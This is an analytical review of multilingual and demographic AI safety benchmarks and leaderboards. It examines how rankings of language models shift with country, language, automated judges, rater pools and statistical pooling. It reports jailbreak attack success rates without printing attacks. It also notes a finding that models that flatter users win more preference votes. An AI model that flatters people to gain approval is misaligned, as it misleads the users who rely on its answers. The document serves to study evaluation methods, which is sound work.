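Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralis v0.1*, asked teams in Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan to write prompts about local hazards. The benchmark, released in July 2026, has 6,448 prompts in eight languages. Each prompt pairs a short text with an image, each usually harmless on its own. For example, a user might ask "Should I gift this?" next to a picture of a clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like "attending a funeral", so a model that recommends the gift gives advice that is physically safe but offensive.

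Pluralis therefore has separate labels for safety and cultural appropriateness. An answer is unsafe if it encourages material harm, physical danger or an illegal act, and legality depends on the country. Advice to pack an e-cigarette for a trip is unsafe in Singapore, which bans them, but not in many other places. Even if raters in two such countries had identical attitudes, they would have to label that answer differently, because their instructions refer to different laws.

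Three local raters judged each answer in the human-labeled sample. The pools were small, with four people for each of three languages in India and three volunteers for Pakistan, one of them a co-author of the paper. Chance-corrected agreement was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. A commercial vendor recruited the raters for the English prompts, while nine co-authors rated the Korean ones, so either the language or the raters could explain the difference.

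The paper scores three unnamed open-weight models by country: A, with more than 100 billion parameters; B, with 20 to 100 billion; and C, with 10 to 20 billion. These are their safety scores, where lower is safer.

| Country and language | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Bangladesh, English | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| India, English | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
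| India, Hindi | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| India, Tamil | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Korea, English | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Korea, Korean | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Pakistan, English | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Pakistan, Urdu | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Singapore, English | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Singapore, Malay | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Singapore, Tamil | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Taiwan, English | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
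| Taiwan, Chinese | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The safety ranking changes. Model B is safer than model A in all three Indian languages, but A is safer than B in both Korean sets. In Singapore and Taiwan, the order depends on the language. Model C is usually, but not always, the least safe.

The scores come from Judge-Pluralis, a group of language models that Parrish and colleagues tuned on the local raters' labels, so they don't establish that Indian and Korean raters rank the models differently. On models with few violations, Judge-Pluralis missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people had identified. If it misses violations more often in one country or for one model, that could create or hide a reversal.

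The scores also seem to be based on few answers. Model B's exact score for India in English is 0.0323, which is one violation in 31, and the other scores match fractions with similarly small denominators. The Korean scores are consistent with about 75 answers per model, which would make the gap of 0.11 between A and B only about 1.7 standard errors. The models answered each prompt once, and a second answer might have been rated differently. In a pilot with 40 Korean prompts, raters gave a model's three answers to a prompt the same safety label only 80% of the time.

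Changing the automated judge matters even more. The researchers convert scores into grades and show how far each grade moves between the most lenient and the strictest judge. Model B's grade for India in English ranges from "Very Good" with the most lenient judge to "Poor" with the strictest. The researchers call the grades preliminary and say they did not intend to create a leaderboard.

Fewer than 1% of the text-and-image pairs appear in more than one country, which would be an obstacle to comparing countries even with a perfect judge and large samples. India and Singapore share Tamil, for example, but their Tamil prompts concern different hazards. Model B might do worse in Korea because Korean raters are harder on its answers, or because it is less accurate on Korean law.

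Changing the label can also reorder models, even when the country and language stay the same. On English prompts for Pakistan, A and C tie for safest with no violations, but A ranks last on cultural appropriateness, with a score of 0.41 compared with 0.13 for C (higher is worse).

### XL-SafetyBench: ten models in ten countries

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) has larger samples, with 5,500 test cases for ten countries, each with one language. Every country has 450 jailbreak prompts, designed to trick a model into giving harmful help, and 100 everyday requests that contain a hidden cultural mistake. One Korean jailbreak prompt concerns fraud involving *jeonse*, a large deposit that tenants pay instead of monthly rent. A translated American benchmark would miss this crime.

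Language models drafted the prompts, and two native speakers per country chose which to keep. GPT-5.2, not the native speakers, scored the models, using the same criteria for all ten countries.

This table gives the attack success rates in four of the countries, in percent, with each model's rank from safest to least safe in brackets.

| Model | United States | France | South Korea | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
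| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 0.4 (1) | 2.0 (1) | 4.9 (1) | 9.1 (1) |
| Grok-4.20 | 3.1 (2) | 34.4 (4) | 38.9 (4) | 26.2 (3) |
| Claude-4.6-Opus | 4.0 (3) | 3.3 (2) | 7.1 (2) | 21.1 (2) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1 (4) | 16.7 (3) | 29.1 (3) | 40.4 (4) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 29.1 (5) | 42.7 (6) | 74.2 (8) | 80.0 (8) |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 30.4 (6) | 34.7 (5) | 61.8 (6) | 78.4 (7) |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.3 (7) | 55.1 (8) | 69.3 (7) | 84.7 (9) |
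| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 (8) | 52.9 (7) | 45.3 (5) | 63.8 (5) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 94.0 (9) | 96.2 (9) | 97.8 (9) | 68.7 (6) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 99.3 (10) | 98.2 (10) | 99.1 (10) | 97.8 (10) |

The top and bottom of the ranking hardly change from country to country. Mistral-Large-3 is last in all ten countries, and Claude-4.5-Sonnet is first in all but India, where Claude-4.6-Opus beats it by 0.2 points, or one answer in 450. The middle changes much more. Kendall's τ between the American and Korean rankings is 0.69, with seven of the 45 pairs of models reversed. It is lowest between the United States and the UAE, at 0.64, and highest between France and Indonesia, at 1, because their rankings are identical.

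Some reversals are too large to be sampling noise. Gemini-3.1-Pro is safer than GPT-5.4 by 18 points in France, while GPT-5.4 is safer by 16.5 points in South Korea. The 450 prompts are not fully independent, because each underlying request appears in three versions. But even with a sample size of 150, counting each request once, both gaps are about three standard errors.

Here the models' ranking changes by country even though the judge stays the same. Differences in prompts and language are enough to cause this, so a changed order in a country-by-country benchmark is not evidence that raters in those countries disagree. The national rankings are still useful, because a Korean company has reason to care that GPT-5.4 resists Korean attacks better than Gemini-3.1-Pro, whatever the cause.

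Choi and colleagues could only partly separate the effect of language from that of country. For seven countries, they gave models the cultural requests in both English and the local language. Models detected the hidden mistake about 47.5% of the time in either language. They did slightly better in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and slightly better in English for Türkiye, Korea, India and Japan. Choi and colleagues did not report the same test for jailbreaks.

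Choi and colleagues' selection of attacks may also favour some models. They kept attacks that had worked against GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano or Gemini-2.5-Flash. If related models share weaknesses, these attacks would be more likely to work on the newer GPT and Gemini models than on Claude or Grok. They acknowledge that the selection may affect models unequally.

A model can also look safe on attack success rate because it fails to understand the questions. CroissantLLM, a small French model, had a rate of 8.0%, which would place it third in France, ahead of Qwen3.5-397B. But 63% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Choi and colleagues report such replies separately from refusals, and a ranking based on attack success alone would not show them.

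Ranking the models by cultural awareness changes the order again. Averaged over the ten countries, Gemini-3.1-Pro is fifth on attack success but first at noticing cultural mistakes, while Grok-4.20 is fourth on attack success and eighth at noticing cultural mistakes.

### Why random errors are a weak test

Choi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's labels on 700 jailbreak answers with those of one native speaker in each of seven countries. GPT-5.2 and the native speakers agreed 82.9% of the time. To test whether the disagreements could affect their findings, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations that flipped labels at random, at rates based on the observed disagreement. They also tried higher rates, including double the assumed error in the five countries their original human check had not covered.

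The mean Spearman correlation between the original and simulated rankings ranged from 0.933 to 0.975. This measure has the same range as Kendall's τ but depends on how many places each model moves. Swapping two neighbours in a list of ten gives a correlation of 0.988. The simulated rankings were therefore close to the original, though usually not identical.

The stability is partly built into the method. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a share *a* of safe answers and misses a share *b* of unsafe ones. A model with a true unsafe rate *p* then has an expected measured rate of

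a + (1 − a − b) × p.

If *a* and *b* are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, a higher true rate always gives a higher expected measured rate. With *a* and *b* both at 17%, true rates of 10% and 14% become 23.6% and 26.2%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.6, so chance is more likely to reverse the order of the two models, but the errors do not bias the ranking toward either one.

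A difference between rater populations may affect one model's score more than another's. Suppose some of model X's answers refuse but then reveal a few useful details, while model Y either refuses completely or helps openly. One population counts partial help as unsafe and the other doesn't. If the stricter population rates 50% of X's answers and 46% of Y's as unsafe, and a tenth of X's unsafe answers are partial help, the more lenient population will report 45% for X and 46% for Y. The order reverses although the two populations disagree on only 5% of X's answers and none of Y's. Random flips at a much higher rate would leave the expected order unchanged because they affect both models equally.

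Choi and colleagues say that their simulations do not rule out systematic bias. Their human labels can't rule it out either, because each native speaker judged only answers to prompts from their own country. Raters from two countries never labeled the same answer, so the data cannot show whether a Korean and a German rater would rate the same model differently.

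## HUMAINE: rankings by age, ethnicity and politics in the US and UK

The country-by-country benchmarks used automated judges. In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models, then measured how the ranking differs by age, ethnicity and politics. The study therefore directly tests whether rankings change between groups of raters, but those rankings mostly reflect general preference. Only one of its five questions concerns safety, and the main differences it reports between groups come from the question about the overall winner.

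All three authors work for Prolific, a company that sells access to paid research participants. In *Beyond Technical Evals*, a page promoting the leaderboard, Prolific cites its own participant pool as a reason to trust the results. A finding that it matters who does the rating is good for Prolific's business, which is a reason to check the numbers carefully.

### Two models, one conversation

The researchers recruited from 22 groups. Six were defined by age (18–34, 35–54, and 55 or older, in each country), eight by ethnicity, and eight by politics, including Democrats and Reform UK supporters. One person could belong to several groups. Each group had its own tournament between models, in which an algorithm favoured pairs that looked evenly matched because their results are the hardest to predict.

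Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, they picked model A, model B or a tie on five questions: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted, "Trust, Ethics & Safety", and the overall winner. Because both models received the same messages, neither could benefit from easier follow-up questions. The models ran with default settings through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many developers' models, so the results may not apply to chatbot apps that add their own instructions and safety filters.

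This produced 119,890 judgments, five for each of 23,978 comparisons. As in PRISM, only the person who held a conversation judged it, so HUMAINE cannot measure how much raters disagree about the same item.

### From votes to group rankings

To allow for ties, Petrova and colleagues used an extension of Bradley-Terry called the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which adds a term ν for how readily people declare a tie on a given question:

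P(A wins) = exp(η) / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = exp(−η) / Z

Here η is model A's lead over model B for a particular rater, and Z = exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν, which makes the three probabilities add up to 1. The scale differs from the basic formula's, so without ties, a lead of 1 means an 88% chance of winning instead of 73%.

Two equal models tie with probability ν / (2 + ν). A tie rate of 10% between equals implies a ν of about 0.22, and a rate of 65% implies about 3.7. A higher ν brings the scores closer together. If a win earns one point and a tie half a point, a model with a lead of 0.5 earns 71% of the points at the lower ν and 59% at the higher one.

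The rater's groups enter through the lead:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Each θ is a model's baseline strength, and each u is the sum of three adjustments to it, for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the sum on the same scale as a single adjustment. These adjustments are the pool-by-model interaction.

Adding up the adjustments assumes that being over 55 changes someone's view of a model by the same amount whether they vote Labour or Reform. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption by comparing the tie rate for each combination of two traits with the rate that simple addition would predict. Deviations from the prediction accounted for 7% of the variation between combinations of age and politics in the United States, but 50% between combinations of politics and ethnicity in Britain. Part of the 50% is noise, because some British combinations had few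 observations (26 for Black supporters of Reform UK). The check also covers only how often people call a tie, not which model they prefer. In the DICES data, the effect of gender depended on ethnicity, which gives some reason for caution about simple addition. HUMAINE has no adjustment for gender.

Another simplification is that ν varies by question but not by group. Tie rates rose from 9.7% among participants aged 18–34 to 12.5% among those 55 or older. The formula can account for the extra ties only through smaller estimated differences between the models for older participants, but these participants may simply be more willing to call a tie.

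### How the prior pulls groups together

A group's own votes are weak evidence for a ranking of 28 models. Petrova and colleagues report between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group. With 2,200 comparisons, each model appears in about 157 on average.

To keep noise out of the group rankings, the researchers used partial pooling, which shrinks each group's adjustments towards zero unless the votes support them. The adjustments have a bell-curve prior centred on zero. The researchers estimated its width, τ, from the votes, separately for each question and for age, ethnicity and politics. The prior for τ is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/12, or 0.083. Dividing that mean by √3 gives a typical group effect of about 0.048. An effect of that size would raise a model's share of the points against an equal opponent from 50% to about 52% on the overall question.

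A simplified calculation shows what this does to a ranking. If group effects have a typical size t, and a group's votes measure an effect with standard error s, the analysis keeps roughly this share of the difference in the votes:

t² / (t² + s²)

With 157 comparisons, s is about 0.084 on the overall question. It is higher on safety, about 0.135, because only 35% of the safety votes favor one model over the other.

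| Typical group effect | Share kept, overall winner | Share kept, safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.048 (the prior's expectation) | 25% | 11% |
| 0.15 (if the votes raise τ) | 76% | 55% |

Suppose model Y leads model X by 0.10 in the whole sample, but X leads by 0.10 in one group's votes, a difference of 0.20. With a typical effect of 0.048, the analysis keeps only 0.05 of that difference on the overall question, so Y still places above X in the group's ranking.

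This is sensible if the reversal was noise. Strong, consistent age differences would raise τ and remain in the estimates. But for the same number of votes and the same typical effect, the method always pulls groups closer together on safety than on overall preference. If young and old raters have similar safety rankings, that is partly because of the prior.

For the overall leaderboard, Petrova and colleagues then reweighted the groups to match census data. For example, a hypothetical model might have adjustments of +0.3 among the young, 0 among the middle-aged and −0.3 among the old. These cancel if the groups are equal in size. If the population is 30% young, 30% middle-aged and 40% old, the weighted sum is −0.03, which is divided by √3 to give a fall of 0.017 in the model's strength.

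Reweighting corrects the size of each group in the sample, but it can't correct for differences between the people who join a study and the rest of their group. For example, people over 55 who do paid studies online may be more comfortable with chatbots than other people their age. Neither the US nor the UK census asks about party, so the political weights must come from another source.

### The young and the old

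Petrova and colleagues measured displacement as the average distance between a model's rank in a group and its overall rank. It was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Ordering the 28 models at random would give an average of about 9.3 places, so even the age groups agreed on much of the order.

Age had the largest effect in the first release too, but the difference between the effects of politics and ethnicity is too small to rely on. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), which announced that release, called disagreement moderate between ethnic groups and low between political groups. The paper has them in the opposite order.

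Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, moved furthest among the examples in the paper.

| | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 or older |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 5th |
| Britain | 2nd | 10th |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro moved the other way and came first among the older groups in both countries. It also led the overall ranking, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. This is compatible with young Americans putting Magistral first, because the 95.6% is the confidence that Gemini is best on average across the whole population. With enough votes, that probability could reach 100% even if every young American preferred Magistral.

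A drop from second to tenth may also reflect a small change in strength, because models below the top two were close together. Partial pooling makes it less likely that the shifts are only noise. But Petrova and colleagues report no comparison with a second sample from the same group, so it is unknown how much of the 2.8-place shift would appear between two random halves of the over-55s. Differences in the topics people chose could also account for part of the shift.

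### Why most safety votes were ties

Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", but in only 10% on the overall winner. That leaves about 8,400 decisive votes on safety and 21,600 on the overall winner. Pairing evenly matched models probably raised both tie rates, but it can't explain the gap between them, since participants judged the same pairs on both questions.

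Prolific offered two possible explanations in the first release. The models may really have been about equally safe, or safety may not have come up in many of the conversations. In the paper, Petrova and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and recommend testing safety with special scenarios.

Many of the conversations probably gave participants little evidence about safety. An automated classification found that 71.5% were requests for information and 10.5% were requests for personal advice. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%, followed by sports, technology and cooking. A participant comparing two chatbots' instructions for roasting a chicken, for example, would learn little about their safety. The quality checks may also have discouraged harder tests, because an automated monitor warned participants who seemed to be trying to manipulate the system, and it might have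 flagged attempts to provoke a harmful answer.

Results from deliberate attacks are strong evidence that the models are not equally safe. Prolific's later data include Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. On the American prompts in XL-SafetyBench, the attack success rates of these four models ranged from 30% to 99%. The tie may still be right for someone who only wants to chat about a topic like football, where the models may be equally harmless.

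It is also doubtful how much the question measured safety, since it covers reliability, transparency and ethical conduct as well. Petrova and colleagues derived their four specific questions from a pilot in which 514 Americans used chatbots for everyday tasks, such as planning meals and choosing gifts, and rated them on 30 scales. The scales included consistency, confidence, transparency, ethical alignment, and bias and stereotypes, but none was named safety or harm. A participant who picks a side on this question may mean only that one model sounded surer of its facts. In their summary of the paper, Petrova and colleagues describe the 65% as difficulty in saying which model people trust.

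Some of the decisive votes may only repeat the overall verdict. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on data through June 2026, found that a single factor explained 65% of the variance across the five answers. The report attributes this to a halo effect, in which people who like a model tend to favour it on everything. But in about 17% of comparisons with an overall winner, at least one specific answer went against that winner. When the trust answer went against the winner, the conversations were concentrated in health, law, relationships and religion. So people seem to judge trust separately when the topic gives them a reason to.

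Raters could choose a tie both when two models handled a dangerous request well and when neither received one, so a tie alone doesn't show that the models are equally safe. A fourth option, "doesn't apply", would have separated these cases. Without it, researchers could compare tie rates by topic for the same pairs of models. If safety ties are much rarer in conversations about medicine or law, the ties on other topics reflect a lack of testing more than equal safety.

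### Safety rankings by group

Prolific released the HUMAINE data with one row per judgment, listing the two models, the question, the choice, and the participant's age, ethnicity, politics and country. This is enough detail for a researcher to keep only the safety rows and fit a ranking for each group. The paper does not report safety rankings by group, and its example of Magistral ranking lower among older participants is not a substitute for them.

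Anyone who tries this will have few votes. In a group with 2,200 comparisons, a 65% tie rate leaves about 55 decisive safety votes per model. If the two sides are evenly matched, the standard error of a win rate based on 55 votes is nearly 7 percentage points. The public files also lack a participant identifier, so an outside researcher can't tell which votes came from the same person.

The number of people is also uncertain. VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* reported 26,000 users in late 2025, but Prolific gives 23,707 people for the much larger data set of June 2026. The earlier figures, including the paper's 23,404, may therefore count some people more than once. If so, the group rankings are based on fewer independent raters than reported.

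The interactive leaderboard lets visitors filter results by group. Tom's Guide's *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th*, which used the first release, reported that every demographic group placed Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, above Gemini 2.5 Pro on safety. This agreement is weak evidence that the ranking survives a change of raters, because with so few decisive votes per group, partial pooling would tend to give every group the leader of the whole sample. Grok-3's lead in the whole sample was also narrow. Prolific called it a "small statistical edge" and advised caution.

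That lead disappeared in the paper, which added one model and about 12% more comparisons to the first release's 27 models and 21,352 comparisons. Its results section puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first on every question, including safety. The platform, the 22 groups and the published formulas had not changed. If first place on safety can change while the rater population stays the same, showing that older or Republican participants favor a different model on safety would take much stronger evidence than that model's rank on the filtered leaderboard.

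Even Gemini's first place is open to doubt. The statement that Gemini led on everything contradicts the paper's discussion section, which names DeepSeek-V3 as the leader on communication style. The claim that Gemini led on safety rests on that same statement. In a later update, reported by VentureBeat, DeepSeek-V3 led on style, which fits the discussion section better.

The same update gave Gemini 3 Pro 69% on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. VentureBeat describes these percentages as how often a model ranked first, and they are probably the leaderboard's estimated chances of being best. They are not shares of people who trusted each model, despite the headline. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro had about a one-in-six chance of leading on safety, although it was almost certainly the overall favourite. A model can also have a 69% chance of being best with only a very small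 lead.

### Newer models on the leaderboard

By June 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 51 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro held the top three places for overall preference, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had fallen to fifth.

The safety question still separated models poorly. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports rankings for the 54 models on the board in July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra ranked 27th overall and 19th on trust and ethics, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked 36th and 33rd, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 38th and 34th. Bhatia warned readers not to make much of the trust ranks, because most matchups on that question were close to a coin flip.

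In Prolific's overall preference rankings, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship placed three to four positions higher in the United States than in Britain, while the reverse was true of the Claude Opus and GPT chat models. Prolific also reports that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge, but the calculation it describes for that figure concerns how much participants wrote in optional comments, which has little to do with the model they picked. Another measure shows almost no link between demographics and judging style, meaning whether someone prefers one model on everything or weighs its strengths against its weaknesses. That finding is more credible because it goes against Prolific's interest in selling demographic samples, but it doesn't rule out differences in the rankings.

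Small differences in preference can move models in the middle of the ranking. In Bhatia's figures, Terra is nine places above Luna but beats it only 57% of the time, so each place corresponds to less than one percentage point of win rate. At that rate, a group that favours a model by three points more than other people do will move it about four places. A shift of several places can therefore be real and still make little difference to someone choosing between models.

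The overall ranking can't substitute for the weak safety ranking either, because people sometimes reward behaviour that a safety test should penalise. Prolific had an automated judge score the conversations for flattery. After adjusting for each model's general strength, an increase of one standard deviation in how much more a model flattered than its opponent raised its odds of winning by 12%. Answers with better-calibrated confidence were slightly less likely to win.

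Prolific now runs a separate alignment leaderboard. *Leaderboards* describes 904 multi-turn scenarios that test models under pressure on honesty, safety, manipulation and related behaviour. These scenarios include the difficult situations that most HUMAINE conversations lacked, but the description mentions no rankings by rater group.

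## Experts and crowdworkers judging the same answers

In HUMAINE, only one person judged each conversation. Jha used two public data sets in which separate pools of raters had judged the same pairs of answers for overall quality, not safety. Each data set also yields a ranking of six models, so the study measures both how often the pools disagreed and whether the models' order changed.

The larger data set, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs of answers. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. The experts had a graduate degree in the relevant subject, according to the paper *ResponseRank* (2025). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Diverging Preferences* that MultiPref's raters came from Prolific. The two pools therefore differ in education but not in platform, a narrower contrast than the one between raters in India and the United States in DICES.

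The other data set comes from MT-Bench, an 80-question benchmark that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Jha compared votes by the benchmark's authors with votes by the people they had recruited, mostly graduate students. This comparison can therefore show only how two groups of well-qualified raters differ from each other, not how experts differ from a crowd.

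### What happens when two raters split

Two raters in a pool give a clear verdict only if they agree, and MultiPref's experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. Jha's main comparison includes only the pairs on which the two raters in each pool agreed.

| Data set | Pools | Pairs | Different label | Opposite winner | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Experts and crowdworkers | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% | 1.00 |
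| MT-Bench | Authors and recruited experts | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% | 1.00 |

A "different label" includes cases where one pool named a winner and the other called a tie. The pools named opposite winners on about 265 pairs in MultiPref and 21 in MT-Bench. Even so, both pools put the six models in the same order in each data set.

To use all 10,461 MultiPref pairs, Jha needed a rule for choosing a label when raters in the same pool disagreed. The rule behind the main leaderboard gives priority to answer A, then answer B, then a tie, so if one expert picks A and the other picks B, the experts' label is A. Jha also tried three other rules.

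| Rule for a split pool | Different label | Opposite winner | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 1.00 |
| Call every split a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 1.00 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 0.47 |

The rule creates many of the reversals in the top row. When the experts split between A and B and both crowdworkers choose B, the rule counts a reversal even though one expert agreed with the crowdworkers. Counting every split as a tie leaves only the unanimous conflicts, which are 2.5% of 10,461, or about 262. The same conflicts make up 9.2% of the 2,885 unanimous pairs, or about 265, and the two counts differ only because the percentages are rounded. The count of about 265 is therefore more informative than any of the percentages.

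The last rule reverses four of the 15 pairs of models. Jha attributes this to a lopsided data set, in which labels favored answer B over answer A by 1.78 to 1. But if every model had appeared equally often in both positions, a rule that favors one position should help all models about equally. The reversal suggests that some models appeared as answer A more often than others. A researcher who picked this rule would have reported, from the same votes, that experts and crowdworkers rank the models differently.

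### How the reversals cancel

In each reversal, one model loses a win and another gains it, so the change in a model's win rate depends only on the difference between the number of reversals in its favor and the number against it.

Each model appears in about 962 of the 2,885 unanimous pairs on average, and experts and the crowd pick opposite winners in about 88 of those. If the crowd prefers the model in 46 of the 88 and the experts prefer it in the other 42, switching from experts to the crowd gives the model four more wins, raising its win rate by 0.4 percentage points. If every reversal were a coin flip, the typical change would be √88, or about nine wins, in either direction, which is about one percentage point.

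The cancellation fails if the crowd consistently prefers something that one model does more than the others. If the crowd preferred the model in 60 of the 88 comparisons, its win rate would rise by 3.3 points. This would be a pool-by-model interaction, and a taste for longer answers could cause it. In a sample of MultiPref disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified by hand, 38% involved the length of the answers, 20% their formatting and 14% errors. (A disagreement could have several causes.)

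Averaging doesn't help anyone who uses the labels one at a time, such as a company training a model on individual comparisons, because the two pools still prefer opposite answers in those 265 pairs. The choice of pool also affects how accurate an automated judge appears, since the three judges Jha tested agreed more with the crowd than with the experts.

### From shifts in win rates to swaps

Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Whether two models adjacent in the ranking trade places depends on the difference between their shifts. If the shifts are independent, that difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.9, or about 2.7 points. Jha reports 2.6, and an unrounded value of about 2.64 reproduces the published results.

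If the shifts also follow a bell curve, the chance that two models with a gap of g points swap is

p = 1 − Φ(g / 2.64),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two models on Jha's leaderboard are only 0.8 points apart. Since 0.8/2.64 is about 0.30, they had a 38% chance of swapping. The chance falls to 5% at a gap of about 4.3 points.

A ranking of K models has K − 1 neighboring pairs, and the order survives only if none of them swaps. Treating the pairs as independent gives

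P(at least one displacement) = 1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1).

Jha's best and worst models are 20.1 points apart. To estimate what would happen on a longer leaderboard, Jha spread more models evenly over the same range. With six models, neighbors are 20.1/5, or 4.0, points apart, and each neighboring pair has a 6.4% chance of swapping order. The chance that all five pairs keep their order is 0.936 to the fifth power, or 72%, which leaves a 28% chance that at least one pair swaps.

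| Models | Gap in points | Chance that two neighbors swap | Chance of any displacement | Expected reversed pairs | Expected τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 6.4% | 0.28 | 0.3 of 15 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 19.9% | 0.86 | 2.2 of 45 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 34.4% | 0.9997 | 13.7 of 190 | 0.86 |

The last two columns extend Jha's calculation from neighboring models to every pair. Jha's probability counts a swap between 14th and 15th place the same as a change of leader. With 20 models, some change in order is almost certain, but 93% of the pairs keep their order, and most of the swaps are between models one or two points apart.

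### Checking the extrapolation

The assumption of even spacing matters a great deal because the real gaps on Jha's leaderboard are uneven. They are 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so the largest takes up more than half of the range. Putting these gaps into Jha's formula gives swap chances of roughly 0%, 14%, 14%, 38% and 17%, and a 62% chance of at least one displacement.

Jha defends the figure of 0.28 by noting that a bootstrap gives almost exactly the same number. The bootstrap resampled the comparisons with replacement and recomputed both rankings each time, and the two rankings differed in 28% of the samples. But the bootstrap keeps the original votes and varies only which comparisons count, while the formula models a new set of shifts between pools. The two results also match only if the formula uses evenly spaced models instead of the real ones. The match therefore looks like a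 coincidence, and it's a weak reason to trust the figures for longer leaderboards.

The standard deviation of 1.9 is also imprecise, because it comes from six numbers. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 1.2 to 4.7. Across that interval, the chance of displacement ranges from 0.04 to 0.79 for six models and from 0.56 to 0.98 for ten, but stays above 0.99 for 20.

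The formula treats swaps as independent, but neighboring pairs share a model. Correcting for this only raises the six-model figure from 0.28 to about 0.29. The error may be larger if models with similar habits shift together. For example, if crowdworkers like long answers, two wordy models from the same developer will both gain, and the gap between them will hardly change. The formula would then overstate the chance that those two swap and understate it for models with different styles.

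The unchanged order on MT-Bench is not very surprising, because Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes (2.7%) to change which model came first. On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes (0.003%) was enough, both of them losses by a top model to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is stable because of its expert raters and carefully designed questions. The questions and the choice of models probably matter more than the raters, because changing the leader still required removing 1.7% of the votes when an automated judge supplied them.

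### A different pool, or only different people?

Jha didn't compare the shift between experts and crowdworkers with the shift between two groups of experts, so the 1.9 points could reflect a real difference between the pools or merely different people voting.

The disagreement over single pairs could arise even if the two pools did not differ. For example, 65% of people in a single population might prefer one answer in every pair, while 15% prefer the other and 20% call a tie. Two people drawn at random would both choose the favorite 42.3% of the time, both choose the other answer 2.3% of the time and both call a tie 4% of the time, so they would agree on 48.5% of pairs. If two "experts" and two "crowdworkers" were drawn from this population, an expert and a crowdworker would be expected to agree as often as the two experts or the two crowdworkers.

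| | Invented population | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters from one pool disagree | 51.5% | 50.1% (experts) |
| Both pools unanimous | 23.5% | 27.6% |
| Different label, if both are unanimous | 23.2% | 23.6% |
| Opposite winner, if both are unanimous | 8.1% | 9.2% |

The invented population comes close to all of Jha's figures, but this doesn't prove that experts and crowdworkers are interchangeable. Real pairs vary in how contested they are, which would make unanimity more common than in the example and probably make conflicts between unanimous pools rarer. MultiPref has more unanimity and more of these conflicts than the example, so the pools may differ modestly. But an opposite-winner rate of 9.2% is not by itself evidence of a difference.

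A similar calculation works for the win rates. Under Jha's leaderboard rule, 29.8% of comparisons have opposite winners and another 15.1% change between a win and a tie. Each model appears in about 3,487 comparisons, so about 1,039 of its results change by a full win and 527 by half a win. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt the model, its total would typically move by

√(1,039 + 527/4) ≈ 34 wins,

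or 1.0 percentage point. Chance at the level of single comparisons therefore accounts for about one point of the typical shift. Since variances add and standard deviations don't, √(1.9² − 1.0²), or about 1.6 points, remains to be explained.

A real difference between experts and crowdworkers could explain the rest, but so could the tastes of the particular people in each pool. *ResponseRank* puts the number of MultiPref raters at 227, while Zhang and colleagues put it at 189. With 227, each rater judged about 184 pairs, so a person who likes long answers would repeatedly favor the same models. If the pools were about equal in size and a given model's win rate varied across raters with a standard deviation of 12 points, that variation alone would produce a shift of 1.6 points between two pools from the same population.

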